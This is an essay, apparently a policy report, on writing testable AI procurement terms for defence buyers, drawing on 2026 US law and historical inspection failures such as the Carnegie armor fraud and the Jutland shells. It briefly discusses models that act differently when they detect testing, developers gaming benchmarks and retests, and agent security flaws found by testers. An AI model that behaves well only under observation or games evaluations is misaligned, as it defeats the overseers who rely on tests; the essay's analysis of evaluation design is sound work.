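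The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the model will meet in use. Three thousand correct summaries of English reports are very weak evidence that the model will summarize Korean reports correctly. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts at zero if the company changes the model.

Repeating scenarios can make a test look bigger than it is. Suppose a tester runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times. If the model handles each scenario the same way every time, the tester has 30 independent results, not 3,000. If the model makes no errors, the buyer can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

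Tests on randomly chosen requests don't measure how well a model resists misuse, because someone seeking weapons instructions will keep trying requests until one works. A requirement against misuse should therefore state how much effort the model must withstand, such as 500 hours of attempts by a skilled team with a given level of access. Testing is even harder when a model can tell it is being tested, because its good behavior in 30,000 trials may not carry over to real tasks.

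### What American law asks for

Section 1533 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, requires the Department of Defense to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, something like a MIL-STD-781 for AI. The framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how a model was developed, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments. The department has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework and until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems with it.

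Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no performance thresholds. They find this partly understandable, since a number written into law would soon be out of date, but they also think the timetable is too slow for a field that releases new models many times a year. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department just 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could adopt the newest models quickly. The department could easily settle those procedures before it has a test to include in them.

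The duty to assess covers only systems that the department has deployed, that at least 500 of its people use each year, and that are tied to important information systems. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems might have too few users to be covered. For example, a targeting tool for a small headquarters staff could fall below the threshold, while an office assistant used by thousands would not.

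Section 1513 puts more direct pressure on suppliers. It requires a security framework for AI that covers poisoned training data, tampering and theft, among other risks, and requires the department to build it into its contracting rules. The law firm Freshfields writes in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which verifies contractors' cybersecurity. McCarter & English, another law firm, notes in *Flag On The Field* (2026) that contractors handling sensitive but unclassified data already have to implement 110 security controls.

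An assessor can check such controls one by one, and a company that falsely certifies its compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. This requirement probably has the best chance of any AI term in the 2026 act of making suppliers spend more on safety. It will mostly protect against theft and tampering, though, and even a perfectly secured model can give bad advice. The act also requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

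According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act also bars the department from buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some waivers. For the intelligence agencies, it calls for testing standards that cover nine qualities, including safety, fairness and trustworthiness. Testers would need a separate measure for each quality before they could fail a model.

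The 2027 act may go further, but Congress had not finished it by late October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging lawmakers to add safeguards. The House passed its version 216–212 in July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, and a motion to take it up failed 50–46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

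The Senate draft contains more requirements that can be tested. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. A tester can trigger the shutdown and see whether it works. The draft would also require the department's operational test office to check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The House version leaves more to the department. The contractor-reporting bill that Vincent covered is also pending.

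### The "unbiased AI" rules

The most detailed terms that federal buyers now put into AI contracts concern bias. A July 2025 executive order requires the government to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office's memo on how to do this, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires every vendor to hand over its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of training, known risks and test scores), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

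An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, details of its safety filters, or an account of its red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Vought told agencies to make the requirements they choose material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

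The department followed on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued three templates: a memo for choosing which documents to request, instructions for bidders, and wording for the contract itself. Compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, and a careful one could use that freedom to add a real safety test.

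Without a benchmark, an official can check that a model card has arrived but has no standard for judging what is in it. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, alongside an "any lawful use" clause for AI contracts. When a civilian agency proposed similar terms, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organizations called the principles ill-defined. ACT (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that judging suppliers by them could lead to arbitrary terminations. Both objections arise because nobody has said how much bias is too much.

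Secrecy can also make a test useless for raising standards. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside companies and contract officers cannot apply a standard they haven't seen.

### Britain's approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers an AI system from planning through retirement, makes senior officials answerable for responsible use, and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. Like the American framework, it does not set acceptable failure rates.

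Its main advantage is that it builds on an established British practice, the safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Unlike the American model card, which describes the product in general, a safety case must address the buyer's intended use, and the buyer can reject it if the evidence is poor.

A buyer can accept a poor safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A directive that requires evidence still depends on a reviewer who is willing to reject weak evidence.

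### Which terms a model could fail

| Term | Could a tester fail a supplier on it? |
|---|---|
| Assessment framework, 2026 act | Not until the department writes the tests and pass marks |
| Security framework, 2026 act | Yes, control by control, once it is in contracts; it covers the company's defenses more than the model's behavior |
| Ban on DeepSeek and other covered AI | Yes, by tracing who made and owns the model |
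| Documents under the "unbiased AI" rules | Only for failing to supply them |
| "Truth-seeking" | Yes for factual questions, if the contract fixes the questions and the pass mark |
| "Ideological neutrality" | Barely; testers can compare answers to matched political questions, but there is no agreed limit on the difference |
| Shutdown and manual control, Senate draft for 2027 | Yes, by trying them, if the draft becomes law |
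| "Appropriate" human judgment, Senate draft for 2027 | No, without a definition of "appropriate" |
| British safety case | Yes, if the reviewer is willing to reject weak evidence |

An official can use Tenaglia's adaptable wording to turn some of the vague terms into tests. For truth-seeking, the contract could require a factual error rate below 2 percent on questions that the department draws at random from those its staff ask. To show this with 95 percent confidence on 1,000 questions, the model could get no more than 12 wrong. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass about four times in five, so a developer that wanted a better chance of making the sale would need a lower error rate.

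## Choosing who does the inspecting

If a contract requires an error rate below 2 percent on randomly chosen questions, someone has to pick the questions, run the model and tell the supplier if it fails. That inspector needs access to the maker's records and to the same product the buyer will receive, and enough skill to notice when a result looks wrong. The inspector also needs to be independent, with neither the maker nor the officials running the purchase controlling their pay and promotion. Finally, the inspector needs the power to reject the product, though this has little effect if the buyer can't do without the product.

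### The Carnegie armor fraud

In 1893 the US Navy kept officers inside the Carnegie Steel Company's mill at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, where the company was making armor for new warships. The contract required the company to anneal each plate (heat it and cool it slowly), harden it in oil and anneal it again, and to state in writing what treatment the plate had received. The officers examined every plate and broke samples of the steel in a testing machine at the mill. They sent the plate they thought weakest in each group to Indian Head, Maryland, for a firing test of two shots that decided whether the Navy took the whole group. One group weighed 348 tons and cost about $180,000.

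The company cheated at nearly every step of the inspection. *Senator's Argument for Government Armor Plant* (1916), a newspaper's text of speeches by Senator Benjamin Tillman, quotes the findings of a House committee that investigated in 1894. Employees gave the inspectors false reports of the heat treatment. They swapped steel samples or stretched them before testing to make them look stronger, and they rigged the testing machine on a superintendent's orders. They plugged holes in the plates and used a copied or stolen inspector's stamp. After the Navy had picked plates for the firing test, they secretly gave those plates extra heat treatment.

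Four employees, not the resident inspectors, exposed the fraud, through a Pittsburgh lawyer who went to Navy Secretary Hilary Herbert in September 1893. John Winkler's 1931 biography of Andrew Carnegie (online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023) quotes Herbert's account. Herbert agreed to pay the men a quarter of whatever the government recovered. They had saved the furnace workers' original penciled slips, which the mill was supposed to have destroyed, and the slips showed that someone had altered the treatment times.

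Captain William Sampson, the Navy's chief of ordnance, tested the armor for weeks and upheld every charge. His board proposed a penalty of 15 percent, or about $288,000. President Grover Cleveland, who had the final word, thought the evidence too uncertain for that. He set the penalty at 10 percent of the price of about 2,650 tons of armor made between November 1892 and September 1893, which came to $140,484.94. The informants' share would have been about $35,000.

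The public learned of the affair only in March 1894, two months after the settlement. The House then voted to remove plates from six ships for new tests, but the Senate never passed the measure. Under the settlement, the company could not be made to pay for such tests.

According to *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*, a later memorandum, the company insisted that all of its armor met the specifications, even though its superintendents had admitted much of the cheating. *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025), an opinion column in American Heritage, defends the company. By its account, the Navy had rejected only three plates, and most of the others were about 5 percent better than the contract required. Charles Schwab, the Homestead superintendent, testified that strong armor always had some holes and that the additive that prevented them would have weakened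 the plate. On this view, only the firing test mattered, and the Navy caused its own trouble by regulating everything else.

Schwab may well have been right about the holes, and a contract that specified only resistance to gunfire would have given him no reason to hide them. But the defense fails because the company tampered with the firing test itself. It re-treated at least three of the test plates, and the Navy accepted 779 tons of armor, worth over $410,000, based on those plates. In December 1894 Carnegie was lobbying Senator Matthew Quay for a provision that would protect the company from fines as long as its armor met the Navy's specifications. Under such a rule, a company could avoid all fines by doctoring the sample well enough.

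The company knew how to make tougher plates, and the inspection led it to do the extra work at night on the ones the Navy was going to shoot at.

An AI developer could do much the same without breaking any rule. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and it came second. The public version ranked far lower. Meta had labeled its entry experimental, so this was not fraud, but a customer who relied on the ranking would have received a different model.

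A contract can guard fairly easily against a developer switching models after inspection. The inspector takes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and later checks that the model on the department's network has the same fingerprint. The check should also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, because a developer can use them to change its behavior without changing the weights.

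### Punishing a supplier the buyer needs

The Navy could not easily have dropped Carnegie. In early 1893 it had ordered 2,927 tons of armor from Carnegie and 3,562 tons from Bethlehem, according to the U.S. Congressional Serial Set, and no other American company had an armor plant. Former Navy Secretary Benjamin Tracy, who had brought Carnegie in, told Tillman that the government was in practice forced to buy from the two companies. Tracy had also calculated that two plants working as fast as the largest English ones could supply armor for only about two battleships a year.

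The company also depended on the Navy. American Heritage argues that Carnegie and his chairman, Henry Clay Frick, paid the fine because a lawsuit might have led the Navy to cancel the contract and leave them with armor nobody else would buy. So the contract continued. Schwab kept his job and became president of the company in 1897. According to the news report *Faked Reports*, employees of a successor company, Carnegie-Illinois Steel, told a Senate committee in March 1943 that the mill had faked strength tests on steel plate for the Navy.

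A fine deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds what cheating saves. If a company expects a 50 percent chance of detection and a fine of 10 percent of the price, cheating pays whenever it saves more than 5 percent of the price. American law is tougher now. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf usually collects between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery. A contract that makes test results material to payment would therefore give a developer's engineers a strong reason to report faked results.

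The Department of Defense can also reject a supplier more easily than the Navy could, because it has agreements for classified work with eight companies. If it dropped one over a failed safety test, its users would still have the others. But its officials would have to be willing to do that, and the blacklisting of Anthropic had nothing to do with a failed test.

### The French state powder monopoly

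Government ownership removes the profit motive that tempted Carnegie, but France's experience with naval gunpowder suggests that it leaves the inspection problem in place. The French state had a legal monopoly on making powder. Its powder service ran the factories and vouched for the product, and the navy had to accept it. The standard charge for naval guns was Poudre B, a smokeless powder based on nitrocellulose, which breaks down with age and heat and can then catch fire by itself.

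On March 12, 1907, the battleship Iéna blew up in a dry dock at Toulon. The explosions went on for more than an hour and killed 120 people, two of them civilians in a nearby suburb. The crew could not flood the magazines, where the ship kept its ammunition, because there was no water in the dock.

Investigators soon suspected the powder. The navy minister had a replica of the magazine built, but the test was inconclusive because the powder in it was not the same age as the Iéna's. A technical commission that included Paul Vieille, the inventor of Poudre B, also failed to reach a definite conclusion. The powder service said its powder could withstand 43 °C for 12 hours, but never explained how that applied to years of storage in a poorly ventilated ship.

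A Senate commission blamed the powder, and the minister resigned in 1908, but the navy kept using Poudre B. Three more explosions on French warships killed 25 men between August 1908 and September 10, 1911, though the powder's part in them is less certain. On September 25, 1911, the battleship Liberté caught fire in Toulon harbor and exploded, killing 286 of its crew and 37 men on nearby ships. *Death in port*, a historical study of how the navy handled the explosion, describes it as the deadliest disaster a French Navy ship ever suffered in peacetime.

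The navy minister, Théophile Delcassé, told parliament that the Liberté's powder dated from 1906 and had passed the required tests, according to the Evening Post's *Defective Powder* (1911). Léopold Maissin, who ran the factory that made it, accused his predecessor, Albert Louppe, of reworking old powder and delivering it as new. Louppe replied that he had followed the regulations. An inquiry could not prove the worst charges against him, and the government dismissed both men, who were also local politicians. A parliamentary commission concluded that directors who wanted their workers' votes had let discipline slip.

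By January 1912 the navy suspected all its powder, even powder made in 1911, because the factories had mixed old material into it, according to the press cable *Result of French Admiralty's Enquiry*. Delcassé ordered daily inspections on every battleship. The New Zealand Herald's *French Powder Risks* (1911) reported that the navy had already told its Toulon base to dump 71 tons of Poudre B into the sea. The navy also began discarding charges more than four years old and stopped gun crews from returning misfired charges to the magazines. The war minister promised uniform manufacturing rules for all the factories.

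Other navies lost ships to magazine explosions too, including Japan's Mikasa in 1905 and Britain's Bulwark in 1914, so state ownership probably did not cause the French disasters by itself. But the monopoly does seem to explain the delay of more than four years between the Iéna explosion and serious reform. The people best qualified to condemn the powder had made it or invented it, and condemning it meant throwing away expensive stock. Among other things, the inquiry recommended a separate powder factory for the navy, which would only have moved that conflict of interest from one ministry to another. A defense department that trained its own AI models would face the same conflict, and would need an outside tester at least as much as one that buys them.

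### Soviet inspectors in the factories

The Soviet defense ministry stationed officers, known as voenpredy (military representatives), in the factories that made its weapons. They checked materials, workmanship and finished weapons, and could refuse to accept them. Each factory also had a quality department, but it answered to the director, whose bonus depended on meeting the production plan. The military representatives answered to the ministry, which was buying the weapons, and a weapon they refused did not count toward the plan.

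Soviet weapons were often good by world standards, while Soviet consumer goods were notoriously bad, and many observers partly credited the inspectors. This is weak evidence, because arms factories also got the best materials, machines and engineers. Mark Harrison and Andrei Markevich, economic historians who worked in the Stalin-era archives, treat the inspectors as an important protection for the army in a market where a factory could sell almost anything it made. But inspectors who lived alongside the factory's managers came under pressure to let faults pass.

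A better test came in January 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government placed similar state inspectors in about 1,500 mostly civilian enterprises. They rejected so many goods that factories missed their plans, workers lost bonuses and industrial output fell that month. Under pressure to keep up production, the inspectors became more lenient, and the scheme faded within a few years. The factories did not have the materials or machinery to make much better products, and the government was unwilling to go without the goods. Strict inspection of AI suppliers would raise safety spending only if the department gave them enough time to fix the problems inspectors found.

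### The Pentagon's testing office

Until the 1980s the US military services largely judged for themselves whether the weapons they wanted to buy worked. Officers whose careers depended on a program had little reason to give it a bad report. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, over the department's objections. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the director, who reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the services carry them out, and, before full production begins, has to report on whether the weapon is effective and suitable. Employees of the contractor that developed the weapon generally can't help run these tests.

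The director cannot stop production, so the office's influence depends on other people reading its reports. In November 2000 the director, Philip Coyle, reported that the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, was too unreliable and hard to maintain for service with the Marine Corps. A decision on full production was due within weeks. In December a V-22 crashed and killed four Marines, and the department did not approve full production until 2005. It is hard to say whether the report alone would have delayed production.

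In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, ended its contractor support, and said this would save more than $300 million a year. The department argued that much of the office's work duplicated testing elsewhere. The services do have large test organizations of their own, but those organizations belong to the services that want the weapons. With more than 200 programs to watch, a staff of 46 can attend few tests in person and will have to rely more on what the services tell it.

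The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would extend the office's work to AI systems. Current law requires testing before full production for major weapon programs, and a commercial chatbot on an office portal probably doesn't count as one.

### Who inspects frontier AI

The most experienced government tester of frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is outside the Department of Defense. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 to test their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when the Commerce Department said that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

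In 2025 CAISI's testing found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was additional safety work, since OpenAI did not know about the flaws until the testers reported them.

CAISI is skilled, and it is independent of both the developers and the military officials who buy from them. Its access to models is less secure because it depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and Tillipman says it lacks resources and a statutory basis. It cannot reject a model. Like the Pentagon's testing office, it has influence mainly when other people read its findings, which became harder in June 2026. By Tillipman's account, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its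 assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued testing internally.

President Trump signed that order on June 2. It calls for a classified benchmark of AI capabilities. Tillipman and the law firm Ward & Berry, in *Harden It or Ship It* (2026), both describe the benchmark as the basis for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can also volunteer a model for review, giving the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but it does not require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request before designating a model.

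The NSA is probably the better judge of cyberattack capabilities, since it knows what foreign hackers can do and carries out its own hacking operations. But it is less independent than CAISI, because it is part of the Department of Defense, whose secretary oversees both the official who designates models and the officials who buy them. A secretary who wanted a particular model quickly could press for a convenient answer.

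A designation also measures how dangerous a model could be, and does not certify that the developer has made it safe. Tillipman still expects it to affect purchases, because most contracting offices can't test a frontier model themselves and will rely on whatever central review exists. An office could require bidders to take part in the review, or give participants extra credit when it scores bids. She thinks extra credit may have more effect at first, because companies respond to it before anyone announces a mandate. But a developer could earn that credit just by submitting its model. For the review to raise safety spending, the contract would have to require the results and proof that the developer had fixed the problems.

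The order set an August 1 deadline for both the benchmark and the voluntary framework, which CBS News found still unpublished in September. The June 5 memorandum directed the department to buy new models faster and gave defense and intelligence agencies until early October to write standard test procedures. Ward & Berry point out that the memorandum does not specify how to divide a fixed budget between speed and testing. The documents that officials can request under the department's October 20 templates are the supplier's own account of its product, as Carnegie's treatment reports were.

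### How much of the inspection to keep secret

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model on published questions until it passed without becoming any safer. Published attack methods would also help attackers, and some of the threats behind the questions are classified. Tillipman, who opposes much of the order's design, accepts that a benchmark revealing its prompts and scoring rules would be gamed almost immediately. Similarly, in the armor case, Carnegie's men could re-treat the right plates because they knew which ones the Navy had chosen and the plates were still at the mill.

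Secrecy about the standard is much harder to defend. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan its safety spending around it, and one that disagrees with a designation has no clear way to challenge it. The government also loses its best chance of influencing the products that everyone else buys. Outsiders can't check whether the test makes sense. Critics of the French powder service had to know what its test was before they could see that 12 hours of heat had little to do with years of storage in a magazine.

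Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to apply it, with the NSA supplying the classified threat details in a separate annex. This would keep any one institution from having early access to every powerful model and so becoming an attractive target for spies and lobbyists. The plan's weak point is who hires the assessors. Sellers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

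Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to fix this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

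The plants spent more on cleaning up because they could no longer count on a favorable report, even though they got no new technology and faced no new limit. The department could copy most of this in its AI contracts by choosing the assessor itself, paying from a common fund and retesting a random sample of the results.

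## Testing under the conditions of use

Even an honest inspector with no stake in the purchase can run the wrong test. Before the First World War, the Admiralty's testers fired armor-piercing shells head-on at steel plates. In battle, shells fell at an angle onto ships that were rarely exactly side-on, and most of the shells that hit thick German armor failed.

An armor-piercing shell is mostly steel, with a small explosive charge near its base. It should punch through armor about as thick as the shell is wide and then burst inside the ship. The best armor of 1900 had a hardened face that shattered a bare point, so makers fitted a cap of softer steel over the tip to take the first shock. According to *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930* (Corker, 2016), the government checked deliveries by firing one randomly chosen shell from each batch, and rejected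 the batch if that shell failed.

This proof made shell makers spend money, because a firm had to solve many problems, from the alloy to the fit of the cap, before it could become an approved supplier. The Sheffield firm Hadfields had perhaps the most advanced company laboratory in the world in 1900, and its chairman, the metallurgist Robert Hadfield, patented nickel-chromium steels for shells. But the proof rewarded shells that were uniform and could pierce a plate head-on, so firms had little reason to pay for anything else.

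### Why nobody changed the test

The head-on test suited the Admiralty's original plans. Naval Gazing's *Shells at Jutland* (2019) traces those plans to the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, where Japanese ships wrecked and burned the lightly protected upper parts of the Russian fleet with "common" shells, which carry more explosive but pierce less armor. The Admiralty concluded that its ships should fire common shells at long range and save the armor-piercing ones to finish off the enemy at close range, where a shell flies almost flat and so hits armor nearly head-on.

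The planned range then grew, because torpedoes made it dangerous to come close and better aiming equipment made distant fire worthwhile. According to *The Long range Battle and Shell debate*, an online history, the range of a typical British torpedo rose from 5,000 to 12,000 yards in two years. In August 1914, ships with 13.5-inch guns in the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, had orders to open fire at 15,000 yards on a clear day. By December 1915 the fleet's commander, Admiral John Jellicoe, did not want to come much closer than 14,000 yards until his guns had beaten the enemy.

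Jellicoe had seen the problem years earlier. In 1910 the navy fired at an old battleship, HMS Edinburgh, and armor-piercing shells broke up on its side armor at angles above 20 degrees. French shells were reportedly getting through and exploding inside. In October Jellicoe, then in charge of the navy's ships and weapons, asked the Ordnance Board for shells that could pierce thick armor at an angle and still be able to explode. In December the Admiralty sent him to command the Atlantic Fleet, and his successor, Charles Briggs, did not treat the request as urgent.

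Briggs was one of several obstacles. *The Long range Battle and Shell debate* cites the historian Iain McCallum, who thinks a good shell was impossible as long as the board kept filling shells with lyddite, an explosive that tended to go off on impact. The navy had already ordered lyddite shells, and an armor-piercing shell was likely to cost three times as much as a common one. According to *Ordnance*, from the same history, Jellicoe lobbied for more realistic trials in 1910, but officials judged them too expensive.

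*Ordnance* also describes most British testing as long-range fire onto deck armor, which seems to conflict with Naval Gazing's account of head-on tests. Naval Gazing is probably right about the proof tests of armor-piercing shells, because investigators were still discovering in 1917 how badly these shells performed at 20 degrees. Routine tests at an angle would have revealed this much earlier.

Another warning came after the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, when captured German officers said that most 12-inch shells seemed to pass through their ship without exploding. Ernle Chatfield, a captain in the British battlecruiser force, wondered whether the shells were to blame, but recalled that "all the experts had faith in them".

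### The shells at Jutland

The British and German main fleets met only once, at Jutland on May 31, 1916. Seventeen heavy British shells hit German armor more than nine inches thick. By Naval Gazing's count, one of these was a high-explosive shell that nobody expected to pierce such armor, and three glanced off. Of the other 13, seven failed to make a hole and five made a hole but did little or no damage behind the armor. Only one, a 15-inch shell that hit the armored base of a gun turret on the Derfflinger, went through and burst inside.

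Yates (1998), in *The Jutland controversy*, thinks that the British navy blamed its shells too much. German accounts blamed the British battlecruisers for missing too often, and a heavy shell that burst outside the armor could still do great damage. Yates also points out that the complaint benefited David Beatty, who had commanded the battlecruisers and declared in December 1916 that bad shells explained the disappointing results of British gunfire. The navy's shell committee thought the hits had done more damage than he implied.

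Yates is probably right that better shells would not have made up for poor aim, but the shells also failed in firing trials on land, where aim was not a factor. In those trials, a committee set up after the battle found that a 15-inch armor-piercing shell broke up on a plate only six inches thick when it struck at 20 degrees. Frederic Dreyer, Jellicoe's flag captain at Jutland, calculated that with good shells the fleet could have sunk another three or four battlecruisers and four or five battleships. He later ran the program to replace the shells, so he had some reason to make the old ones look bad.

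### Passing on a later try

Naval Gazing reports that the navy had often issued shells that failed their proof tests. Bad shells can also pass without anyone breaking a rule, if the rule allows retests.

Suppose that half the shells in a batch are bad, and that the batch passes if either of two shots succeeds. Both shots fail a quarter of the time, so the batch passes 75 percent of the time. Allowing a third shot raises this to 87.5 percent. In general, if a share q of the shells is bad and one success in k shots is enough, the chance of passing is 1 − qᵏ.

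| Share of bad shells | One shot | Either of two succeeds | Any of three succeeds | All three must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A rule that passes a batch if any of three test shots succeeds will pass nearly half of the batches in which four shells out of five are bad. It also leaves the maker little reason to improve, because raising the share of good shells from 50 to 80 percent increases the chance of passing only from 87.5 to 99.2 percent. Under the strictest rule in the table, the same improvement increases it from 12.5 to 51.2 percent.

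Requiring every shot to succeed would reject many good batches, so makers can fairly ask for a second chance. *A Proposed System for Testing Armour-Piercing Shot* (Canadian Bureau of Mines, 1943) examined this problem. Canadian inspectors required 80 percent of the shots they fired to go through the plate. If they fired ten, a batch that exactly met the standard would still fail about a third of the time.

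One retest with ten more shots raises that batch's chance of passing to about 90 percent, and the half-bad batch's chance only from about 5 to 11 percent, so a single retest does little harm. But after 12 tries, the half-bad batch has an even chance of having passed. The bureau concluded that almost any rejected lot would pass eventually. Inspectors never retested the lots they had accepted, so retesting could correct only wrongful rejections, which favored the maker.

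The bureau found that the plates varied too. Inspectors set the speed of the test shots by first firing four standard shots at the plate, but a second set of four could give a noticeably different speed. The bureau suggested setting aside a large, uniform stock of shot as a reference. When a batch did unusually badly, inspectors could fire reference shot at the same plate to see whether the batch or the plate was at fault.

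Both lessons apply to AI. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a developer can sometimes turn a failure into a pass by running the test again. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A contract should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report every result. A retest is reasonable if the developer has repaired the model after a failure, but it needs new questions, because the repair may have worked only on the old ones. The tester can also run an older, well-understood model alongside the new one. If the older model's score suddenly changes, the test has become easier or harder.

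### A new shell and a new standard

The committee on the Jutland shells issued a bland final report in March 1917, but by then Jellicoe was the navy's professional head and had made Dreyer director of naval ordnance. Dreyer found faults in every part of the shell. The caps were too soft and tore off when the shell struck at an angle, and the bodies broke up. The lyddite often exploded on impact, and the fuzes had no effective delay and sometimes did not work at all.

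Dreyer's team ordered trial shells in May 1917. They strengthened the body, fitted a heavier and harder cap, and replaced lyddite with shellite, a less sensitive mixture. Under the new trial standard, a 15-inch shell had to pierce a 10-inch plate at 20 degrees. A 12-inch shell had to pierce six inches at the same angle, a test the old 15-inch shell had failed. Mass production began in December, and the first shells reached the fleet in April 1918. *British WWI-Era APC Shell AP Cap & Windscreen Weights* (Okun, 2018) reports that the navy painted them green to distinguish them from the old ones.

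Work on better shells stalled for more than six years after 1910, then took less than a year once the admirals who wanted it were in charge. The suppliers were much the same firms, so they had probably been capable of making better shells all along. Large wartime orders, which the firms had lacked in peacetime, also helped.

*Progress in Gunnery Material, 1921* (1921), an Admiralty handbook, shows why officials had found realistic testing expensive. A 35-ton armor plate cost about £8,000 and could take four 15-inch shells, so each shot used up about £2,000 of armor. The shell cost about £120. Unsteady flight was a serious matter because it could make the result meaningless and require another shot.

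According to the handbook, the navy also put a slightly harder proof test into a contract with Hadfields, then went back to the old terms when all but one of the test shells failed. By then it was guaranteeing orders to Hadfields and another Sheffield firm, Firth, to preserve the skills for making large armor-piercing shells, so it had little choice of supplier. A buyer in that position can hold suppliers to a standard they have shown they can meet, but may have to pay for research before it can raise the standard.

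The plate proof was only a partial test, because the shells fired at thick armor carried dead weight instead of explosive. Other tests checked the explosive and the fuze separately. To see whether everything worked together, the navy fired live shells at real ships, including HMS Swiftsure, the battleship once meant for Chile, and the captured German battleship Baden. One shell went through nearly 14 inches of Baden's armor at an angle of 19 degrees. According to the handbook, the new shells were very efficient against the battleships of the day, but British fuzes could fail to go off after passing through thin metal.

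### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo entered the Second World War with three serious faults, each of which made the others harder to detect. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had both designed and tested it, so the government, like the French powder service, was judging its own product.

The torpedo carried a secret exploder that was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the hull. In 1926 Newport fired two torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. Newport did not fire another live torpedo at a ship before the war. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy was reluctant to give up target ships. The Navy once offered an old destroyer on condition that Newport use no live warhead and refloat the ship if a torpedo sank it by accident.

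In trials without explosives, Newport used a lighter, water-filled head so that it could recover the torpedo. With a real warhead, the torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting and could pass too far below a ship. The instrument that recorded depth in the trials had the same kind of error as the torpedo's own depth control, so the records did not show the problem.

Submarine crews reported repeated torpedo failures in the first months of the war. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, the admiral commanding submarines in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes at a fishing net. One set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, criticized his method, but admitted in August, after more tests, that the torpedoes ran too deep.

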